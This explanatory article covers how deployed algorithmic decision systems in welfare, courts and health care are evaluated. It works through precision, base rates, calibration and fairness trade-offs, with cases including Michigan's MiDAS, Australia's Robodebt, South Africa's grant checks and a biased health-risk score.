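# How deployed algorithmic decision systems are evaluated, and what human review adds

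## What is an algorithmic decision system, and what does it mean for one to be right?

An algorithmic decision system is a rule or model, together with the procedure around it, that makes or recommends decisions about individual cases. Courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, hospitals to find patients who may have sepsis, lenders to approve loans, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to review more closely. The model can be simple arithmetic, as in the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American judges consult before trial, which scores nine factors with whole-number weights. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that most criminal risk tools now in use appear to rest on similar, older statistical methods. Machine learning, in which software fits a model to past cases, seems to be rare in that field.

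The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that replace or assist human judgement, whether they run on fixed rules or on generative AI. For example, it includes a program that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the software derived. It excludes a program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age, since applying the rule requires no judgement.

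These systems range from full automation to decision support. Under full automation, the algorithm's output takes effect without a person examining the case. A spam filter, for example, moves an email to the junk folder before anyone has looked at it. Under decision support, the algorithm gives a score or recommendation and a person decides, as when a program recommends that an officer approve or deny a benefit application. Many systems do both. A recruiter may choose among the applicants that a résumé-screening tool forwards, but if nobody opens the other résumés, the tool alone has rejected those applicants.

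### Prediction, threshold and action

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the process into steps that discussions of accuracy tend to conflate. The model takes what the organisation has on record about a person, X, and produces a risk score R(X), the estimated chance of some outcome Y. A threshold t turns the score into a label, "high risk" if R(X) is above t and "low risk" otherwise. A decision D follows, such as detaining a defendant or treating a patient, and the outcome comes only after that.

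A British fraud tool illustrates these steps. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published in December 2025, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and labels some requests high risk. A DWP employee reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score or know that a model made the referral, and also receives some control-group cases mixed in with the flagged ones. DWP states that the model makes no automated decisions, but the record also compares waiting times for flagged requests with those for requests "approved automatically", so some applicants evidently get their money without anyone reviewing the case.

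The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid out 1.4 million Universal Credit (UC) advances in 2024/25. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that over three years staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged. Those refusals stopped the payments. As Raji and colleagues put it, telling a decision-maker that a risk is 80% cannot by itself improve anything.

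Sometimes a budget sets the threshold. DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to local councils about Housing Benefit, offered them £21.43 for each review of the 200,000 claims with the highest risk scores in the country. DWP refreshed the scores every month, so a claim could drop off the list because other claims had moved above it, even if the household's circumstances had not changed. Where a budget does not set the threshold, somebody has to choose it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk as a normative question that no data can answer, because a lower threshold catches more of the people who would reoffend but also flags more of those who would not.

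### Counting the errors in 1,000 applications

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 benefit applications, of which 30 are fraudulent. Its tool flags 90% of the fraudulent applications and clears 90% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Honest | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 124 | 876 | 1,000 |

The tool wrongly flagged 97 honest applicants, who are called false positives, and missed 3 fraudulent ones, who are called false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged, which here is 27 of 124, or 22%. Nearly four in five flagged applicants are honest, even though the tool is right about 90% of honest applicants and 90% of fraudulent ones.

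The reason is the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole population of cases. Here it is 3%, so honest applicants outnumber fraudulent ones by more than 32 to 1, and a small share of a very large group outweighs a large share of a tiny one. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of fraud caught and c for the share of honest applicants cleared:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

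With b at 3%, precision is 0.027 / 0.124, the 22% above. If the base rate rises to 30% and the tool stays the same, precision climbs to 79%. At a base rate of 1%, it falls to 8%. Low base rates are realistic for this kind of work. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from Britain's National Audit Office, puts overpayments at 3.3% of benefit spending in 2024-25, though that figure measures money rather than claims and combines fraud with honest error.

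Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool gets right, is a poor guide here. The tool scores 90% (27 plus 873, out of 1,000), but a tool that flagged nobody would score 97% and catch no fraud. Ratios can mislead too. DWP reports that its advances model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. That is a gain over chance, but how many flagged people are innocent also depends on the base rate of fraud. If the ratio compares hit rates, 97 of every 100 flagged people would be innocent at a base rate of 1%, and 40 of every 100 at a base rate of 20%.

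Calibration is how well the risk scores match actual rates, so about 20% of the cases given a risk of 20% should turn out to have the outcome. If the tool in the example gave each flagged application a risk of 22% and each cleared one 0.3%, it would be almost perfectly calibrated. If it gave each flagged application 90% instead, it would flag the same people but badly mislead an officer reading the scores. A model that gave every applicant a risk of 3% would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for telling them apart. Statisticians call the ability to tell cases apart discrimination (which here has nothing to do with unfair treatment). They usually measure it by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation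 of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends judging medical models mainly on discrimination, calibration and utility, where utility is whether the model leads to better decisions on average.

With calibrated scores, the choice of threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) makes this point in answer to the claim that algorithmic decisions are neutral. Let M be the harm from a missed fraud and F the harm from a needless flag. Flagging a case with risk p is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is above F / (F + M). The threshold should be 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 20% if a missed fraud is four times as bad. In the example, the agency flags 97 honest people to catch 27 fraudulent ones, so its practice makes sense only if one missed fraud is worse than about 3.6 needless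 flags. That might be reasonable where a flag means a short phone call. Where a flag means that the rent money stops, F is much larger, and the threshold should be higher even with the same predictions.

### Why a test before launch does not settle performance in use

The Housing Benefit tool was far less precise in general use than in its pilot, which DWP ran with 16 councils in 2019. In the pilot, 64% of the high-risk claims reviewed led to a change in the benefit, against 22% of the medium-risk ones, and the department concluded that the model was a good predictor. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that 37% of flagged claims were wrong in 2020-21, 34% in 2021-22 and 37% in 2022-23. A civil liberties group had obtained these figures from the department.

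Nobody has shown publicly why the figure fell, but there are several possible reasons. Sixteen councils may not be representative of the whole country. The live scheme also let councils skip claims they had reviewed within the past year and take the next one down the list, which would bring in lower-scoring cases. Different staff did the reviews, perhaps with different diligence, and any changes they missed were not counted. The reviews still returned £2.71 for each pound spent in 2021-22, according to The Guardian. Whether the tool worked therefore depends on whether it is judged from the Treasury's point of view or from that of the roughly two in three reviewed households whose claims were correct.

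The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many American hospitals bought, is a similar case from medicine. Its developer reported an AUC above 0.80. Raji and colleagues recount that when outside researchers tested it on thousands of hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. These results conflict less with the developer's figure than they seem to, because an AUC averages over every possible alert threshold and a hospital has to use one. But a hospital that had read only the developer's figure would have had little idea how many cases the model would miss or how often it would raise alerts. Liu and colleagues note that this gap is common because organisations often buy models developed for a different population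 or task.

A test on stored records also leaves out the staff and what they do in response to a score. In a ward with constant false alarms, nurses learn to ignore the pager, so the hospital can miss a case that the model caught. When staff do act on a high score, the patient may get early treatment and never develop the condition that the model predicted. Researchers call this effect performativity, and it means that a prediction can look wrong because somebody acted on it. Some outcomes can't be observed at all, such as whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. A later section covers this problem.

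### Three questions about whether a system works

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research on courts by three questions: how well the algorithm predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it.

The court tools predict better than chance but far from perfectly. One systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, and very few validation studies of such tools report calibration. A court cannot tell from these results whether to prefer a tool to its judges. In the example of the 1,000 applications, experienced officers reading every file might catch 28 of the frauds and wrongly suspect only 50 honest applicants. They would then do better than the tool, even though it has real predictive power.

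People and algorithms are hard to compare because they work from different information. A judge may notice things that no database records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but may also be tired or react to things that predict nothing. An algorithm uses only the recorded facts but tends to apply them in the same way each time. Whether the judge's extra information or the algorithm's consistency matters more depends on the task and the tool, and the court studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review give mixed results.

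Psychologists were debating whether formulas could predict better than experts long before courts had software. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas, and in nearly all of them the formulas did as well or better. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas that gave every factor the same weight could often predict better than experts. More complex models since then have not always done much better than simple ones. Liu and colleagues report that in a contest to forecast outcomes such as evictions and school grades from survey data, machine-learning models did about as well as simple benchmarks that used a few well-chosen variables.

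Even when the formula clearly performs better, its effect depends on how people use its advice. If officers approve all of the 124 flagged applications, the tool stops no fraud. If they refuse them all, they stop 27 frauds but turn away 97 honest people. If they investigate and sort them all correctly, they stop the same 27 frauds and only delay the honest applicants. The tool's precision is 22% in all three cases. In one large pilot, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it, according to Liu and colleagues. People who depart from the advice aren't necessarily misjudging risk. A judge passing sentence, for example, also weighs deterrence and retribution, which no risk score measures.

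An algorithm that does worse than people overall may still improve their decisions if it gets different cases wrong than they do, and if they can tell which cases it gets wrong.

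## How do errors arise when no person checks the decision?

An officer cannot correct an algorithm's mistake without seeing the case. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide thousands of cases of suspected benefit fraud. MiDAS could select a claim, record a finding of fraud, impose a penalty and start collecting it without an employee opening the file. The state later reviewed more than 60,000 fraud findings from those years, so the count of how many were not upheld covers an unusually large number of cases.

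The agency was short of money when it commissioned the system. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

### How MiDAS arrived at a finding of fraud

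MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. The fullest public account of the next steps comes from a lawsuit by five claimants, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system ran on logic trees, fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency had written.

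When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had agreed to electronic contact, or 14 if they used the post. If no answer came in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Claimants who did answer could still be found to have committed intentional fraud, because some of the multiple-choice options led to that finding even if the claimant had also indicated that any false information was unintended. The software had no means of assessing intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake.

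The wage data caused a separate problem. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each week, but employers often reported pay by the quarter. The agency's answer was "income spreading", which meant dividing the quarter's pay evenly among its weeks. A person who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden earnings in March. Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice listing wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014, and an overpayment of exactly $362 for each of those 13 weeks. Such uniform figures look like the result of a division. (Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case is not a simple one of proven innocence.)

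Many people did not learn of the accusation in time to contest it. For those who had chosen electronic contact, the agency posted the questionnaire and the finding to an online account and sent an email asking them to log in. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped claiming benefits in 2013, argued that the email was generic and gave her no reason to think it mattered. Paper notices went to old addresses. One notice to Michelle Davison came back as undeliverable in November 2014. She gave the agency her new address the next month, but it did not resend the questionnaire. In its notices, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought the person had lied. It gave people 30 days to appeal and did not mention that it could accept a late appeal for good cause.

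The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, plus interest. Cole's penalty was $18,824 on an alleged overpayment of $4,706, and Cahoo's was $28,380 on $7,095. If people did not pay, MiDAS issued orders to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages. Davison said she first heard of the finding when her federal refund went missing.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims of the four people still in the case. In its defence, the agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices, they could appeal at several levels, and it took no money until months or years later. Cahoo had admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. The court did not decide whether the notices met the constitutional standard. These safeguards all depended on the claimant reading a message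 and acting on it, and no employee had to find out why a claimant had not done so.

### What Michigan's own review found

In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported the results of its review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Upheld |
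|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

If the reviewers were right, the share of findings they upheld is each process's precision, meaning the share of its findings that were correct. The reviewers did not uphold about 34,000 of the computer's findings and about 10,000 of those that had gone to an investigator. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a Michigan court also approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr.

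Carr gives the system's error rate as 93%, a figure that often appears in accounts of MiDAS. It came from the first 22,427 computer-only cases that the agency reviewed. If the final total includes those cases, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining 17,768, which lowers the overall rate to 85%. The lower figure better describes the whole period.

The agency did not assign cases to the two routes at random, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not show how much having an investigator helped. Investigators received cases that called for further review or action, and those cases may have been stronger from the start. If 15% of the people in the computer-only group and 56% of those in the other group had committed fraud, the review would have produced the same figures even if the investigators had approved every file unread.

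The review could also have understated what investigators contributed. It covered only findings of fraud, so it left out people whom investigators had cleared. If investigators dismissed thousands of weak accusations, the table would not directly show it. The agency also did not look for fraud that either process had missed. A process that accused hardly anyone could have had a very low reversal rate and still missed most fraud.

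It is also unclear which cases belong in which group. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but its final report in August put only 22,589 in the investigator group. Court files show that a case could be partly automated. In one example, an employee typed in the handwritten answers that Hyon Pak, another of the five claimants, had given two years earlier, and opened fraud cases against him. MiDAS closed them about four hours later with findings of fraud. Employees who decided a case themselves were supposed to use the same logic trees as the software.

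In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency, people had received benefits for which they did not qualify but had not intended fraud. Kristen Mendyk, for example, conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. Such a person may still owe the original overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times as much. The 85% therefore measures how often the agency could not support the accusation of fraud, and the share of people it had paid correctly was much lower.

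The interim figures give more detail about what the staff were doing. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports on the first 14,454 cases that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed from the group with staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, or about 4,900 cases, the original finding came from averaging wages over a quarter. Reversals for all other reasons made up only 13% of the cases reviewed.

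The employees had not stopped the averaging error. Averaging was the agency's policy, so an employee who followed the instructions would reach the same answer as the computer. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency then reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which was often hard to get. Some people who really had worked while claiming benefits probably had their findings reversed too.

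In another 15% of the reversals, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. A person might have caught these errors by phoning the claimant before the decision. In 5%, there had been no overpayment. The Michigan data therefore give some reason to think that human checking can help, but they also include thousands of cases where staff involvement did not help because the rule was wrong.

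### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services made the averaging error in a national scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, soon nicknamed Robodebt. According to ACS, the country's professional body for computing, the department took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income that recipients had to report every fortnight. If the figures differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

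Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her income for the year is 13 × $1,000, or $13,000. The system divides that by 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned $500 in each one, including the 13 in which she was out of work.

Suppose, for simplicity, that her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. At the average of $500, her benefit should have been $200 lower each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe $2,600, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but she was not claiming then, so that error doesn't reduce the calculated debt.

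Averaging can also understate real overpayments. A man who earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, reported none of it and earned nothing for the rest of the year would also have an average of $500. He would get a bill for $2,600 when he owed $5,850. The method is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim unemployment benefits because their income has just changed.

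A mismatch with tax records can still be a sensible reason to look into a claim. Before Robodebt, officers used it that way and could ask an employer for pay records. The new scheme largely removed that step and left the recipient to explain the difference. The department went back as far as the 2010-11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which APRA, Australia's financial regulator, summarises the official inquiry. People could therefore need payslips from a job they had left five years before. If they did not produce them, the department relied on the average.

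Estimates of the scale vary with what is counted. ACS says 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. None of these figures is an error rate like Michigan's. Some recipients may have owed money, but an average could not establish whether they did or how much.

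The Federal Court found the method unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the following year. Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt Royal Commission, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. The scheme was also a bad deal for the state. The Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* has a chapter on the scheme's economic costs, including "the unreality of its projected savings" and the cost of cancelling the debts.

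### South Africa's automated grant checks

Michigan and Australia accused people of taking too much, while automated checks in South Africa have kept people from getting a benefit at all. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with little or no income. The country's social security agency checks each application against government databases, such as tax and student-aid records, and with the applicant's bank. The agency refuses the grant if deposits in a month exceed R624.

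Two campaigning organisations challenged this in court. In the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the judge noted that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because government bodies did not update them regularly. A person could stay on a list of students or taxpayers long after they stopped studying or paying tax, and the agency did not check why the name was there. The bank check used current information, but it did not establish whether a deposit was income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit might be a loan or money that belongs to somebody else. Some applicants also share an account with relatives.

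The rules did not let applicants submit new evidence on appeal. For example, someone who had received R700 from a cousin for a funeral could appeal but could not send in a letter from the cousin. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

Nobody has a firm count of the wrongful refusals. The campaigners relied on a 2021 report which suggested that the system was rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. The report based this estimate on the age of the unemployment data, then one to two years old, and on how often South Africans move in and out of work, not on an audit of individual cases. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in August 2026, the campaigners' lawyer put wrongful exclusion at up to 33% and said that 99% of appeals fail. If an appeal only repeats the original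 check on the same data, the failure rate is weak evidence of whether the original refusals were correct.

Rejection rates and audits of refusals also leave out people who never apply. In April 2022 the government made applications online-only and cut the income limit from R595 to R350 (it later raised the limit to R624). Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April because fewer people applied. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and the agency approved about 69% in both months. Gaffley attributes the drop in approvals to the new digital process. Some people may have had no smartphone or internet connection, and the lower income limit may have put others off.

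The High Court ruled in January 2025 that the database and bank checks were unconstitutional, and that the agency must let people apply in person and submit new evidence on appeal. It held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments. The judge also concluded that the government was using the checks to keep the number of recipients down. If so, the system was meant to save money partly by turning away eligible people.

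The government disputes this and has appealed. The Treasury argues that the bank check is the most reliable proof of income available and that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud. Its critics have not shown how many ineligible people would be approved without the checks. The department's lawyer told the appeal court that the online system reaches 15 million people a month, which its staff could never do by hand. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the court had not ruled and about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

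### Why the same errors recur

The worst errors in these systems came from rules that the software applied as designed. MiDAS averaged quarterly wages because the agency wanted it to, and the South African bank check counted every deposit because that was how the government defined income. A programmer could have tested either system against its specification and found no fault. To find the mistake, somebody would have had to compare the rule with the law or with a real claimant's circumstances.

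Bad data matching is harder to spot because each record may be accurate. An Australian's tax record could be correct for the year but not show what the person earned in one fortnight in June. A student-aid record may have been correct when somebody entered it. The error comes from applying a record to a different period or kind of payment, and the agency could not detect it from the data alone.

Treating a failure to reply as proof of guilt causes errors even if guilty people are less likely to reply. Suppose an agency sends questionnaires to 1,000 people, of whom 100 have committed fraud. If 60% of the fraudsters and 40% of the honest people fail to answer, that is 60 fraudsters and 360 honest people. A rule that treats every non-reply as fraud would be wrong in 360 of 420 cases, or about 86%. The error rate is high because the base rate of fraud is low, as it was with the fraud tool in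 the previous section.

People fail to reply for many innocent reasons. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Michigan's agency made the problem worse because its new questionnaire did not warn claimants that failing to answer would lead to a finding of fraud, even though its consultants had suggested a redesign so that claimants would not think answering was voluntary.

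Automation also changes how mistakes are distributed. If 100 officers each decide 400 cases, and each has a 10% chance of misunderstanding a certain rule, about ten of them will get it wrong, affecting roughly 4,000 of the 40,000 cases. Their colleagues will probably notice the different results. If one program decides all 40,000 cases and has a 10% chance of containing the same mistake, the expected number of affected cases is still 4,000, but the actual number is either zero or 40,000. If it is 40,000, there are no correct decisions to compare them with.

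Appeals do not necessarily stop a mistake of this kind, because a successful appeal may change only one case. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual decisions, but the government continued the scheme until 2019. A shared mistake is easier to repair, though, once somebody accepts that it exists. The agency can change one rule and search its records for everyone affected, which would be much harder if a hundred officers had each misread the law differently.

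The director of the Michigan agency eventually switched off the automatic fraud decisions after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 ruling in the claimants' case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. An agency lawyer testified that he had earlier advised against the logic trees for fraud and that the agency had not followed his advice. The consultants had recommended that an examiner review each decision the computer proposed. They had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. That reluctance may have let some fraud go unpunished, but it had also protected people from weak accusations, and the software had no similar safeguard.

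Michigan's reforms brought employees back and also changed other parts of the process. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to keep having trained staff review every potential fraud case. It also agreed to obtain wage records it could match to a particular week, to send findings by post as well as email, and to delay collection while an appeal was pending. The weekly wage records would have prevented many of the false findings even if the computer had kept deciding alone.

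## How does bias get into a live system, and how is it measured there?

Robodebt's averaging was unreliable for anyone with an uneven income. Other systems make more mistakes about one group than about another, or give one group less help than its members need. An algorithm can have this kind of bias without anyone intending it, even if it has no record of a person's race or sex.

### Where bias comes from

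Developers often train a model on an organisation's past decisions, so the model repeats whatever was wrong with them. Suppose that 5% of renters and 5% of homeowners make serious errors in their benefit applications, but caseworkers have investigated 40% of the renters and only 20% of the homeowners, choosing them at random. With 1,000 people in each group, the files will show 20 errors by renters and 10 by homeowners. If the developer counts everyone else as error-free, the model will rate renters as twice as risky. The agency will then investigate more renters and find more errors among them, which will seem to confirm the model. (A later section covers racial disparities in child protection, where past records raise a similar worry.)

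A model can also do badly on a group because it has little data about them. Suppose 300 of 10,000 past cases come from a minority group, and the model gets 30% of those wrong and 10% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 10.6%, so anyone looking only at that figure would hardly notice the problem.

Leaving out a protected trait such as race, sex or nationality may not prevent bias, because other data can stand in for the trait. If migrants move house more often than other people, a model that counts past addresses will partly sort people by migration status. Leaving the trait out can even make predictions worse. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a medical risk model for which Black participants' family history was less completely reported. Without information on race, the model underestimated their risk. Adding race improved the model's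 calibration and raised the share of Black participants in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

### A health score that predicted cost

Another source of bias is a proxy outcome, a recorded measure that developers use in place of what the decision is about. The best-known example comes from American health care, where many health systems use risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial score, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

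At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, even though the algorithm did not use race.

The algorithm predicted patients' costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include trouble getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. The hospital treated the lower predicted spending as a sign of better health.

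To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that a real tool would have to predict, so a hospital might not achieve the same change. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

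The illness model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

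The same month, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which sold the tool, telling it either to stop using the algorithm or to show that it did not discriminate, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The researchers had also found that the model predicted cost well, but they objected to using cost to decide who needed care.

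Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted cost and illness, which reduced one measure of the bias by 84%, according to the Star Tribune (Chicago Booth gives 86%). *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later showed that analysts could detect the badly chosen outcome using only 1,024 patient records. A US regulation on discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions has applied since May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024).

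### Three measures of equal treatment

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of people who had the same score. There are several other ways to check whether a tool that flags people treats two groups equally.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit applications, it was 10%. Equal false positive rates mean an honest person faces the same risk of a wrongful flag in either group. Equal precision means a flag is equally likely to be right in either group. Equal calibration means the scores match actual rates in both groups.

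Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both findings and explained why they could occur together.

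With b for the base rate and s for the share of true cases caught, as before, and v for precision:

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × s

If precision and the share caught are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with precision of 60% and 60% of true cases caught in each:

| | Group with a 40% base rate | Group with a 20% base rate |
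|---|---|---|
| True cases | 400 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Other people flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Precision | 240 of 400, or 60% | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| False positive rate | 160 of 600, or 27% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

Suppose a better tool lowered the false positive rate to 10% in both groups and still caught 60% of true cases. In the group with the 40% base rate, it would flag 240 true cases and 60 other people, for a precision of 80%. Precision in the other group would still be 60%, so a flag there would be twice as likely to be wrong, and that group's members would have reason to complain.

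In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending. These base rates may be biased if they depend on whom the police arrest. But as long as the recorded rates differ, a tool that is equally precise for both groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and catch the same share of recorded reoffenders in each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of those who do not, and suppose that x and y are the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals its base rate, so:

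b = b × x + (1 − b) × y

For given values of x and y, only one value of b satisfies this equation, unless x is 1 and y is 0. So either the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can nearly meet all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result also applies to people who estimate risk without a computer.

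An organisation therefore has to decide which kind of inequality matters most for its decision. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recommends using measures of inequality to check the whole process for discrimination, rather than as targets for the software to meet.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few agencies have measured bias as thoroughly as Amsterdam's welfare department. Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 and later gave reporters the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so it ran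 the reporters' tests itself and sent back the totals.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first review so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

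The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that might stand in for them, such as postcodes.

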